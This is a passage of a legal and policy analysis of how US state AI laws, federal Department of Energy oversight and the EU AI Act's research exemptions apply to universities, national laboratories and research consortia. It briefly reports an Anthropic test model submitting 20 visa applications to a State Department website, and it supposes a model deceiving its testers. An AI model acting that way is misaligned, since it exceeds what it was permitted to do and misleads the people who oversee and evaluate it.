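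A consortium could also stay below the revenue threshold even if its members are rich. If ten universities set up a separate nonprofit to train a model and none of them controlled it, they would not be its affiliates, and only the nonprofit's own revenue would count. A subsidiary that one university controlled would have to add the university's revenue to its own.

Small developers face much less legal pressure because the fines in New York, Illinois, and California apply only to large frontier developers. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and Illinois has the same limits. A small laboratory that never published its transparency report would be breaking the law in all three states without risking these fines. In California, however, an employee whose job includes managing the risk of critical incidents can sue a frontier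 developer of any size for retaliation, ask a court to stop it, and recover legal fees.

Other provisions show that the drafters gave little thought to universities. Large developers in New York and Illinois must file a disclosure statement with the state and pay a share of the program's running costs. Privately held companies must list everyone who owns at least 5% of them in the statement, a requirement that cannot apply to a nonprofit university because it has no owners.

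### Contractors at federal laboratories

The companies that run national laboratories easily fit the definition of a person. UChicago Argonne, LLC, for example, is a limited liability company, which New York and Illinois both list. California has no list, but *Wells* is a useful guide. It held that the private operators of charter schools were persons even though the law treated their schools as part of the public system. The contractor would be the frontier developer because its employees do the training.

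The contractors are unlikely to fall below the revenue threshold. The University of Chicago controls Argonne's contractor, so the university's revenue counts. Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC runs Livermore in California, and Brookhaven Science Associates, LLC runs Brookhaven on Long Island. Each of these two companies has several organizations behind it, and it may be unclear whether any one of them controls it. But each laboratory's budget exceeds $500 million a year, and a state could treat the government's payments as the contractor's revenue. A contractor might reply that most of this money belongs to the government and only passes through the contractor's accounts, and that only its management fee is revenue.

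All three laws exclude the "lawful activity of the federal government" from what counts as catastrophic risk. This exclusion does not itself exempt federal laboratories, because it limits which risks count and has no effect on who is a frontier developer. A contractor could leave the government's own lawful use of a model out of its risk assessment, but it would still have to consider how someone who stole the weights might use them.

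The contractors' protection comes from intergovernmental immunity, a constitutional doctrine that limits how far states may regulate the federal government. In *Hancock v. Train* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that Kentucky couldn't require federal facilities to obtain state air-pollution permits, because Congress hadn't clearly agreed to that requirement.

*Goodyear Atomic Corp. v. Miller*, a later U.S. Supreme Court case, applied the principle to a federally owned nuclear plant in Ohio that a contractor, the Goodyear Atomic Corporation, operated for the Department of Energy. A worker injured in a 1980 accident there sought extra compensation, alleging that the company had broken a state safety rule. According to the decision's summary, such a facility is shielded from direct state regulation even when a private contractor does the work, unless Congress provides "clear and unambiguous"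 authorization. The worker won because a federal statute lets states apply their workers' compensation laws on federal property. Congress has passed no similar statute for state AI laws.

The doctrine also bars a state from discriminating against the federal government or its contractors, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *United States v. Washington* (2022). The court struck down a Washington State law that made it easier for federal contract workers at the Hanford nuclear site than for other workers in the state to claim compensation.

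The AI laws of California and Illinois treat federal contractors like any other private developer, so a claim that these laws discriminate against the federal government looks weak. The claim looks stronger against New York's law, which exempts the state-backed Empire AI consortium entirely. Brookhaven's contractor gets no exemption, though it might train a similar model for similar scientific reasons. The contractor could argue that New York has favored its own project over the federal government's. New York would answer that it treats the contractor the same way it treats private developers such as Google.

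The argument about direct regulation is stronger, at least for work that the Department of Energy orders on its own machine. A state that told Argonne's contractor how to secure weights on a federal supercomputer would be regulating how a federal facility operates. Requiring the contractor to publish a web page about a finished model interferes less, and a court might treat it differently. The protection would be weakest if a contractor trained a model for a private customer, because that would be harder to call a federal function.

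SB 53 also doesn't apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal government entity and a frontier developer. The Department of Energy could therefore write a term into Livermore's contract that forbids a disclosure California requires. A contract that didn't address the disclosure wouldn't create a conflict. The New York and Illinois laws have no such clause.

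All three states also let developers satisfy some duties by following equivalent federal rules. California and New York allow officials to accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of the state's own if it is at least roughly as strict and is meant to address catastrophic risk. If a state accepted the department's own reporting rules, a contractor could comply without conceding that the state had any authority over the laboratory. Illinois also requires the federal standard to include independent audits, so a federal standard is less likely to qualify there.

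### The same training run under each law

Suppose that eight organizations each train a general-purpose model with slightly more than 10^26 FLOP in 2028, when all the duties are in force, and publish the weights online. Suppose also that publishing the weights counts as releasing the model in all three states. In the table, "settled" means the statute's wording gives a clear answer, whether or not a court has confirmed it.

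| Who trains the model | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Settled: covered, large | Settled: covered, large | Settled: covered, large |
| University of California | Arguable: "person" is undefined | Settled: not covered | Settled: not covered |
| Cornell | Settled: covered, large | Settled: exempt for academic research on AI. Arguable: releasing the weights | Settled: covered, large |
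| MIT | Settled: covered, large | Settled: covered, large | Settled: covered, large |
| Small nonprofit laboratory | Settled: covered, no state fines, but staff can sue | Settled: covered, no state fines | Settled: covered, no state fines |
| Argonne's contractor | Arguable: immunity | Arguable: immunity | Arguable: immunity |
| Livermore's contractor | Arguable: immunity, contract clause | Arguable: immunity | Arguable: immunity |
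| Brookhaven's contractor | Arguable: immunity | Arguable: immunity, including discrimination | Arguable: immunity |

Some laboratories raise two of these problems at once. The University of California (UC) itself holds the contract to run Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which houses one of the Department of Energy's main computing centers. To apply its law there, California would have to show both that UC is a "person" under that law and that the state may regulate work at a federal laboratory.

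A federal project can also have a developer that the states can easily regulate but can't fine. If the training of Genesis-Science-1, the Department of Energy's science model, passed 10^26 FLOP, the company Arcee AI would be the frontier developer. Because Arcee secures its own computing, it would have a much weaker claim to immunity than a laboratory's contractor. But unless its revenue exceeded $500 million, it would have only the basic duties, and none of the three states could fine it for ignoring them.

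## Federal oversight of model training at US national laboratories

If the states can't regulate a federal laboratory directly, overseeing the models it trains falls to the federal government. The Department of Energy has more control over its laboratories than any regulator has over an AI company. But no published federal document seems to require a laboratory to write a safety framework, assess risks before training or report safety incidents for a model it trains itself.

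### How the department controls a laboratory

The Department of Energy oversees its laboratories mainly through their operating contracts, which set out the contractor's work, its fee and the rules it must follow. Many of these rules are departmental orders listed in the contract, on subjects such as cybersecurity, accident reporting and classified material. A federal contracting officer can add an order without the contractor's consent, so the department could require Argonne to adopt an AI safety framework, or later drop that requirement, without waiting for Congress.

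A site office of federal employees, at or near the laboratory, supervises the contract from day to day. It also helps grade the contractor each year on matters such as scientific results, worker safety and security. A poor grade can reduce the contractor's fee and its chances of keeping the contract. The office could object to a dangerous training run only if its staff recognized the danger. Their job has traditionally required knowledge of construction, budgets and laboratory safety rather than machine learning.

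The Department of Energy's inspector general can audit a laboratory, obtain its records and investigate complaints from its staff, but can only recommend changes. Congress controls the budget and can summon laboratory directors to testify. Both tend to act after something has gone wrong. Auditors also need rules to check a laboratory against, and hardly any rules cover the safety of trained models.

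The department's nuclear rules are much stricter. Before a contractor can run a nuclear facility with significant hazards, it must analyze what accidents could happen and how it would prevent them, and the department must approve the analysis. Training a large AI model involves no equivalent step.

### The Genesis Mission

President Donald Trump started the Genesis Mission on November 24, 2025, by signing the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025). The order directs the Secretary of Energy to build a shared platform of supercomputers, cloud services, scientific data, AI models and automated laboratories. The mission aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

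The order set a fast schedule, but none of its deadlines concerned the safety of the models. The secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 national challenges, in fields that included biotechnology and nuclear energy, and 90 days to identify the computers available. The secretary then had until day 120 to choose the first datasets and models, and until day 240 to review the laboratories' robotic facilities. By day 270, August 21, 2026, the secretary was to try to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge.

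The order requires the platform to meet federal standards for classification, cybersecurity and supply chains. The department must vet outside collaborators, who must follow "uniform and stringent" rules on access to data, models and computers, as well as privacy and export-control law. These rules would make it harder for a spy to steal a model, but they would do little about a model that was dangerous in the hands of an approved user or after the laboratory had published it.

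The secretary must also report to the president every year on the platform's capabilities, users, scientific results and partnerships with companies. The required topics do not include accidents, dangerous capabilities or safety test results, though the secretary could add them.

The projects that the Genesis Mission has funded are easier to identify than the models that the laboratories have trained. The Department of Energy counted 297 projects in the first year (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 projects, on subjects such as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals, according to Horwath's *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission* (2026). A funded project may use an existing model without training a new one. The laboratories are also building models themselves,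 through efforts that include AuroraGPT and the 16 early model teams.

The models team, which includes experts from all 17 laboratories, coordinates much of this work. The Department of Energy's April 2026 fact sheet, *Genesis Mission Models Team*, lists three main products the team will develop: versions of leading companies' models adapted for the department's use, specialized models trained on scientific data, and agents that can run simulations, carry out experiments and manage production. The agents pose a different risk from the other two products because a mistake could affect physical equipment before anyone noticed.

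The team also promises open tools and benchmarks for testing each model's safety, robustness and scientific validity. Every model is to have a "model card", a short document describing it, in a searchable repository. This is the closest the mission comes to a public safety process. But the fact sheet doesn't define safety, set a schedule for the tests or specify what result would stop a release, so a team could run every benchmark, find a serious problem and still publish the model without breaking the promise.

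### What a laboratory must do before training a model

Neither the Genesis order nor the fact sheet would require Argonne's staff to write a safety framework before training a general-purpose model of their own on Solstice. Since April 2025, the White House budget office has required federal agencies to test AI and assess its impact before relying on it for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. Those rules cover how agencies use AI, so they wouldn't ordinarily apply to training a research model.

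A second presidential document, National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, directs the national security agencies to make sure the AI systems they adopt are reliable and controllable. Trump issued it in June 2026, and the Congressional Research Service summarizes it in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The memorandum could matter for a model that a nuclear weapons laboratory built for its own use, but it describes the qualities a system should have when an agency adopts it rather than requiring a risk assessment before training.

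Incident-reporting rules at the laboratories cover the theft of a model more clearly than dangerous behavior by the model itself. If an intruder copied a model's weights from a laboratory's computers, the department's cybersecurity rules would almost certainly require a report, even if no one was hurt. That is stricter than what state laws require of companies. But if the model deceived its testers or gave a novice usable help with a pathogen, there would be no break-in to report, and no existing category of report clearly fits.

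This gap has had little effect so far because no laboratory is known to have trained a model above the state threshold. The weapons laboratories may also have their own classified rules. But Solstice could cross that threshold in about 12 days, and the department will have to decide before then whether to make the safety testing it has promised a condition of training.

### Federal rules written for companies

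The federal government has also tried several times to oversee AI companies. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 came closest to imposing binding duties. It directed the Commerce Department to require companies developing very large models to report on their training, security and safety test results. Until the department set its own technical conditions, the threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a separate lower threshold that no US state law has.

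The order required "companies" to report on models, and it was doubtful whether that word covered universities. It separately required companies, individuals and "other organizations or entities" to report large computing clusters, so this second duty could have covered a university computing center that only hosted other people's training.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out the order. It would have required quarterly notices from anyone who planned to train a model using more than 10^26 operations, or who acquired a cluster with a peak speed above 10^20 operations a second. The proposal covered entities organized under US law and had no exception for academic research, so private universities would have had to report, and state universities probably would have too.

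At the chip speed assumed earlier, Solstice would peak at about 2.5 × 10^20 operations a second, well above the proposed threshold. The Department of Energy would own the machine, however, and the rule probably would not have required one federal department to report to another. The contractor, a private company in possession of the cluster, seemed closer to the kind of body the rule was meant to cover. The question became moot when Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, before the rule became final.

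#### Voluntary review before release

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2, 2026), lets developers voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out any mandatory license or advance approval.

The review applies to "covered frontier models", which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) identifies using classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. Training compute is not part of the definition, so a small laboratory model with exceptional hacking skills could qualify. The ability to redesign a biological virus would not qualify a model on its own.

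The order does not limit "AI developers" to companies, so a laboratory or university could volunteer. But the agencies designed the framework around companies that release a model to selected customers first. A university that releases its weights to everyone at once would have to delay publication to take part, and would gain less from the early partnerships the framework offers.

The order doesn't name the Department of Energy among the agencies that run the review, but it lets those agencies coordinate with others. The Congressional Research Service warned that the voluntary review leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part or 30 days is too short to find the risks. It also saw a shift in federal policy from AI safety toward AI security, meaning the protection of systems from attack. The Genesis order also emphasizes security.

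#### The September accord and the October demand

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies promised strong internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to review the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text leaves open the possibility of turning these steps into law later.

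No laboratory or university signed the commitments that AI companies made to the White House. The Department of Energy could still require an outside audit like the one in those commitments, and could enforce it more easily than the White House can with the companies, because it could write the audit into each laboratory's operating contract.

Ten days later, the White House made a firmer demand. After Anthropic disclosed that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a State Department website, a new White House task force told AI companies to report and fix security incidents involving their models. The task force called this a national security obligation but named no penalties (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). UChicago Argonne, LLC trains AI models, but few people would call it an AI company. A laboratory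 in the same position would be wise to report incidents to the Department of Energy and let it inform the White House.

#### The draft federal statute

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a bipartisan House draft, comes closest to giving the laboratories the same duties as companies. It defines a frontier developer as an "entity" that has trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, with its affiliates, took in more than $50 million in the previous year. Developers that took in more than $500 million would also have to publish a safety framework. Licensed private auditors would check whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk.

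The draft differs from the state laws in ways that matter for public centers:

- Stealing a model's weights would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt, and the developer would have 15 days to report it.
- A nonprofit laboratory with a $20 million budget would owe nothing, however large its model, because the revenue test applies to every duty.
- Penalties of up to $1 million a day could fall on any frontier developer, including one with only $60 million in revenue.
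- Private universities would have no research exception, even in New York.

The draft does not define "entity." The term easily covers a laboratory's contractor, and because the law would be federal, the contractor couldn't claim immunity from state regulation. "Entity" also fits a public university better than "person" does, although courts often expect Congress to be explicit when it regulates the states. The Department of Energy is harder to cover because it is funded mostly by appropriations, and a revenue test makes little sense for it. As in the state laws, the definition of catastrophic risk excludes the federal government's own lawful activity.

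The draft also has a section on the "federalization" of state laws about model development, which suggests the draft would displace at least some of them. Congress has not enacted it, and the Congressional Research Service still described it as a discussion draft in July 2026.

| Federal instrument | Who it covers | A laboratory's own model | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order | Companies training large models; owners of large clusters | Doubtful for models, arguable for clusters | Rescinded in January 2025 |
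| Proposed Commerce rule | US individuals and entities | Contractor probably covered | Never final |
| Genesis Mission order | Department of Energy and its partners | Covered, but only for security, access and vetting | In force |
| Executive Order 14409 | AI developers that volunteer | Laboratory could volunteer | In force |
| September 2026 accord | Six companies | Not covered | Voluntary |
| October 2026 reporting demand | AI companies | Unclear | No stated penalties |
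| Great American AI Act | Entities above the compute and revenue lines | Contractor probably covered | Draft |

### The department as builder and tester

If the Department of Energy wrote safety rules for its laboratories, it would be judging its own work, because it builds models through the Genesis Mission. Its experts also test companies' models for weapons knowledge and advise on what counts as dangerous. The 2023 order required the department to develop tools for such tests, and the draft statute would require the Commerce Department's testing center to consult the Secretary of Energy on its methods.

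The Department of Energy might be too lenient with itself, because a strict standard for biological risk could delay its own biology models and the officials responsible for the Genesis Mission have promised the president fast results. Testers who also build models could treat a company too harshly if its product competes with theirs, or could learn its secrets.

The Department of Energy also depends on the companies it tests. It lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI among its partners in the Genesis Mission. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 technology firms including Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the mission's consortium. No public evidence suggests that the department has softened a test result for a partner, but many results are classified,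 so outsiders would have trouble finding out.

The usual reply is that nobody else can do the testing. A tester has to know how warheads work to judge whether a chatbot's answer about one is correct, and in the United States that knowledge is classified and concentrated in the weapons laboratories. Moving the tests to another agency would mean either sharing the secrets more widely or testing badly. This reply is convincing for nuclear weapons but weaker for biology, where universities, health agencies, the military and private companies all employ people who could recognize dangerous advice.

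The reply also doesn't require the same people to build and test the models. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the weapons laboratories, is a semi-autonomous agency within the Department of Energy, while the Under Secretary for Science leads the Genesis Mission. This gives the testers some distance from the builders in principle, but the models team draws on all 17 laboratories and builds models for both parts of the department, so the testers may not be very independent in practice.

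Congress has dealt before with the conflict between promoting a technology and regulating its safety. Until the mid-1970s, the Atomic Energy Commission did both for nuclear power. Critics thought the promotion had weakened the regulation, so Congress split the commission in two, and the half that did research and built weapons was later absorbed into the Department of Energy. In 1988, Congress created a separate board to review safety at the department's nuclear weapons sites. The board cannot give orders, but the Secretary of Energy must respond publicly to its recommendations. A similar board for AI, with members cleared to see classified information, would let the laboratories keep testing while someone outside them checked their judgment.

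The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the NSA on similar grounds, because Executive Order 14409 lets the agency's director both set the classified standard and decide which models meet it. The article proposes using outside assessors from federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, reasoning that they have no stake in the result. The national laboratories belong to the same legal category, but they now build models too, so this reasoning applies poorly to them.

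### The Commerce Department's testing center

The Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is the obvious alternative. It tests AI models for security risks and doesn't train large ones. Its budget is very small, though. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November 8, puts it at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The draft statute would authorize $100 million a year.

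The center had no permanent leader in November. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The center had also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and in August Congress began asking why.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed an account from the news site The Information that three senior officials would move there and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

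Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings that embarrass the AI industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more money and influence. The center could gain both and still lose its independence. The halt in publication began before the reported move, so the new arrangement can't be its only cause. Without published results, nobody outside the government can tell whether the critics are right.

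The move also creates a problem for the national laboratories. The Genesis order gives Kratsios, as the president's assistant for science and technology, "general leadership" of the mission. If the reports are accurate, a laboratory that asked CAISSI for an outside opinion on a Genesis model would get it from people who answer to one of the mission's leaders.

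## When the EU AI Act's research exclusion applies

The US state laws can apply to a team from the first day of training, whereas most duties in the EU's AI Act begin when a model reaches the market. A European university could therefore train a model of any size and study it for years without having any duties under the Act. It is less clear whether the Act applies if the university publishes the model, because lawyers disagree about whether giving weights away counts as research or as supplying a product.

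### Two exclusions for research

Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models both built and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on any system or model before it enters service or reaches the market. Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis (2026), in *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions*, call these the scientific-use exemption and the development-phase exemption. A finished model can keep the scientific-use exemption as long as it is used only for science. The development-phase exemption ends when the model is released, but it also covers commercial work. The Latvian company Tilde could rely on it while training on JUPITER, even though it always meant to publish the model.

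The development-phase exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. A hospital that tried out a diagnostic system on patients would have to follow the Act's testing rules, even if the system was years from sale.

The most important duties for large training runs apply to general-purpose models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Apertus and BLOOM easily qualify. A model that reads only genetic sequences probably wouldn't, however much computing it used, so these rules have the same weakness in biology as New York's.

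### Sole purpose

In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025), Matteo Pistillo of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, mainly asks whether the Act covers companies that use a model only in-house, but the answer affects universities too. Pistillo reads "sole purpose" strictly, to mean that a team must both build and use the model only for science.

That reading has some odd results. Meszaros and colleagues give the example of a university that buys a company's lung-cancer tool and uses it only for research. The tool gets no exemption, because the company built it to diagnose patients. They consider the law unclear when developers start building a tool for patients but finish it purely for research.

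The Act doesn't define scientific research. Pistillo looks for a definition in the EU's chemicals law, which also treats scientific research more leniently than product-oriented research. That law considers the work's scale and purpose, and defines scientific research as experiments under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Pistillo's closest equivalents in AI are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study the fault, and models built to show how a network reaches its answers. Work on using chips more efficiently would count as product-oriented.

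A limit on scale would hurt public computing centers, since a run on thousands of chips would not count as laboratory scale. Pistillo acknowledges this difficulty, noting that the Large Hadron Collider is also enormous. The EU's data protection law has no size limit, and its explanatory text counts applied and privately funded research as scientific. Data protection law seems a fairer comparison for universities than chemicals do, because a larger quantity of a chemical can expose more people, while a large model that only its makers can use exposes nobody outside the laboratory.

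The purpose of the work is a better test, but it is often hard to apply. A university may train a language model to learn how training works and also hope that local companies will use the model. Meszaros and colleagues note that some public funders require scientists to find a private partner before the research has any clear application.

According to a University of Tübingen summary, Michèle Finck, who studies law and AI there, argues that both exemptions are ambiguous and leave researchers unsure when the Act covers their work. Finck calls for clearer guidance on interpreting them. Kostov (2026) adds that even a complete exclusion for science can protect scientific freedom too little if it covers only work done solely for science.

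### Putting into service

Putting a system into service means supplying it for its first use, directly to a user or for the developer's own purposes. Wernick and Meding (2025), in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, point out that Article 2(6) mentions only putting into service. On their reading, the article protects a laboratory that builds a system for its own experiments or gives one to a research collaborator, but not a laboratory that places a model on the market.

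Meszaros and colleagues read the exclusion more broadly and would also exempt a system placed on the market solely for research. The wording better supports Wernick and Meding's narrower reading. Article 2(8) mentions both placing a system on the market and putting it into service, while Article 2(6) mentions only putting it into service, so the omission looks deliberate.

A university can also lose the exclusion without publishing anything. Under the Act, a system combines a model with other parts, such as a chat window. Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, treats a model as being on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Pistillo relies on this passage to argue that the Act covers much in-house use.

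Suppose a university trains a model for linguistics research and then connects it to a chatbot that advises students on enrollment. On Pistillo's reading, the model is now on the market, even though nobody can download it. Recital 97 makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to serving outsiders and do not affect people's rights. The chatbot probably wouldn't qualify, because students depend on its answers, though a tool for the university's own programmers probably would. However, recitals aren't binding, and Pistillo accepts that whether the Act covers in-house use remains an open question.

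### Placing on the market

The Act defines "placing on the market" as first making a model available in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays for it. A university that releases a model for free can therefore still be placing it on the market. To claim otherwise, it has to argue that publishing a model isn't a commercial activity.

The Commission's Blue Guide, a general guide to product law, describes commercial activity as supplying goods in a business-related context. A nonprofit can meet that description, depending on what it supplies, how regularly and with what intent. Occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists do not count. Wernick and Meding think "commercial activity" is broad enough to cover professional work at a university, and they note that the Act's definition of a provider includes public authorities.

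The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models also list uploading a model to a public repository for direct download as an example of placing it on the market. The Act's open-source rules suggest that free publication can count too, since the Act would hardly need to exempt publishers of free models from some duties if it didn't cover them. But Meta and other companies also publish free models, so the exemptions would still have a purpose if the Act didn't cover free models from universities.

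Universities can reasonably reply that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects scientific freedom and that, according to Recital 109, people who develop models for scientific research need not comply with the duties for general-purpose models. Pistillo answers that a recital can't widen an exemption beyond the article it explains. Wernick and Meding answer that lawmakers protected scientific freedom by writing specific exemptions, none of which covers publication.

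Wernick and Meding also argue, from a dictionary definition of research, that an investigation can be complete without publishing the model. This is unconvincing, because other scientists often need the weights to check the results, and major AI conferences encourage authors to share them. The purpose requirement is a greater obstacle to excluding a published model. Once a model is public, anyone can build a product with it, and the university can no longer easily say that the model is only for science.

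A university that regularly publishes general-purpose models and encourages businesses to use them should assume that the Act applies. A team that releases one model alongside a paper has a better argument for exemption, but no court has confirmed that reading of the Act. According to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, a repost of a Commission statement, researchers and others have asked for clearer guidance on both exemptions. The statement specifically mentions pre-clinical research and product development, so any guidance may not settle the question for language models.

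### The duties and the open-source relief

Articles 53 and 54 apply to providers of general-purpose models. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk.

| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
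| Public summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, if the provider is outside it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Testing the model and reducing systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Reporting serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Protecting the model and its physical infrastructure from attack | No | No | Yes |

To qualify for the open-source relief, a provider must publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. The license must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a license restricted to research doesn't qualify.

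Wernick and Meding advise researchers to allow access only for research and to make everyone who downloads the model agree to that condition, though they admit that this works less well for general-purpose models. Restricting access would strengthen a university's claim to the research exclusion, but if the claim failed, the university would have lost the open-source relief too. For a general-purpose model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, an ordinary open-source license is usually safer. The university could still argue that it is exempt, and if that argument failed, it would owe only the copyright policy and the data summary.

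The open-source exemption from documentation makes sense for smaller models because outsiders can inspect much of what the documents would describe. It doesn't apply to models with systemic risk because inspection doesn't make a dangerous model safe. Recital 112 notes that protective measures may be harder to apply after an open-source release, when the provider can no longer recall the weights.

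Article 51 sets the threshold for systemic risk at 10^25 FLOP. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing it or learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception but must supply the evidence. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or reach are comparable to those of models above it, so training with 9 × 10^24 FLOP doesn't guarantee the lighter treatment.

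These duties also limit how far a team can rely on Article 2(8). Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as its use, and providers who sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models commit to managing risk throughout the model's life, including before release. A team that plans to publish a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations would be unwise to treat training as exempt and leave safety work until release, because an intruder might copy the weights before then.

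### Who the provider is when a consortium trains the model

Tilde is clearly the provider of its model, since it trains the model and publishes it under its own name. Under the Commission's guidelines, the provider of a model built by a consortium is usually the coordinator but may be the consortium itself, depending on the case.

Charles University coordinates OpenEuroLLM, so it would usually be the provider of that project's models. This could surprise a university that expected an administrative role. The coordinator of a European research project commonly distributes the money and deals with the funder, but each partner manages its own staff. As provider, Charles University might have to answer for the security of weights on a machine it doesn't run, or for data that another partner collected. A written agreement could require the partners to cooperate, but it wouldn't remove the provider's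 duties to the Commission.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four responsibilities that providers of the largest models should assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance that the controls work. The people who hold these responsibilities need enough staff, money, information and computing, which the provider's management bodies oversee. A company can assign the responsibilities to its board, executives and auditors, but a consortium of 20 institutions may have nobody above the project with the authority to order a partner to stop. It would need to create that authority before training began.

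Signing the Code is voluntary and doesn't guarantee compliance. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, only official technical standards can create a legal presumption that a provider has complied. The Commission hadn't yet requested any such standards for general-purpose models.

A host center has no obligations under these articles merely for supplying the machine. Jülich didn't develop Tilde's model, and EuroHPC JU doesn't become a provider by buying the computer. But if a model has systemic risk, its provider must protect the "physical infrastructure" as well as the model, and only the host center can do much of that work. The provider would therefore need security commitments from the center, and the Commission would hold the provider responsible if those commitments proved inadequate.

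A center can also be both host and provider. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center has trained language models on its own machine, MareNostrum 5, and published them under its own name. It therefore has the same duties as any other publisher.

The Act also covers providers outside the EU. If Argonne published AuroraGPT's weights on a site open to Europeans, the contractor that runs the lab or the US Department of Energy could be a provider under EU law. Under the open-source exemption, the provider would not have to appoint a European representative, but only if the model had no systemic risk.

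### Four training runs

Suppose a public university in Prague uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP on a EuroHPC machine to study how a model's abilities develop, and only its researchers ever run the model. The research exclusion applies under all of the competing readings. The AI Act therefore wouldn't require the university to test the model for dangerous abilities or to report a theft of its weights, although EU cybersecurity rules might require it to report the theft.

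If the university instead trains a smaller model, with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and publishes the weights under an open-source license, it is probably a provider under the Commission's guidelines. It would then need a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. The summary could take a lot of work if the data came from thousands of websites, but keeping records from the start would make it much easier to write. Adding a demonstration website would turn the model into a system, which could bring separate rules on chatbots or on sensitive uses such as grading students.

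A commercial partner makes the scientific-use exemption much harder to claim. If a software company joins the project because it wants to build a product, science is no longer the sole purpose, even if the university's scientists have no interest in sales. Article 2(8) would still cover the partners' joint development work. But that protection could end before the public release if the university gave the company an early copy to use in its business, because supplying a model privately can also place it on the market.

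Meszaros and colleagues ask whether a model that begins as pure research loses its exemption retroactively when someone finds a commercial use for it. The Act does not answer this directly. Recital 25 suggests that the duties begin when a product of the research reaches the market, so the earlier work would stay exempt. If the exemption were lost retroactively, a scientist could break the law years before having reason to think it applied. The partners should still agree in advance on who will publish the model under its own name, since that body will probably be the provider.

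The duties are heaviest if a consortium publishes the weights of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. EUROPA, which Domyn leads, might face these duties if it trained with somewhat more computing than its reported prize would supply. As coordinator, Domyn would usually be the provider. It would have to notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it found and protect the weights until release. After release, it would also have to report serious incidents, although it couldn't see how people used the model on their own computers. The Code of Practice calls for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights, within five days of learning of it.

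A public university that coordinated the same project would have the same duties as Domyn. These duties do not depend on revenue, and the Act has no separate exemption for public bodies. Because the research exclusion has no compute limit, the university could still claim that it released the model only for science, but the Commission would have strong reasons to reject that claim. If it succeeded, a university could publish a model as capable as a company's without testing it.

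### Enforcement against public bodies

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness. BLOOM, published in 2022, is in this group.

National regulators supervise many AI systems, but only the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models. It works through its AI Office, which can demand documents and evaluate models. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. An order to withdraw open weights would stop new downloads from the original site but wouldn't affect existing copies.

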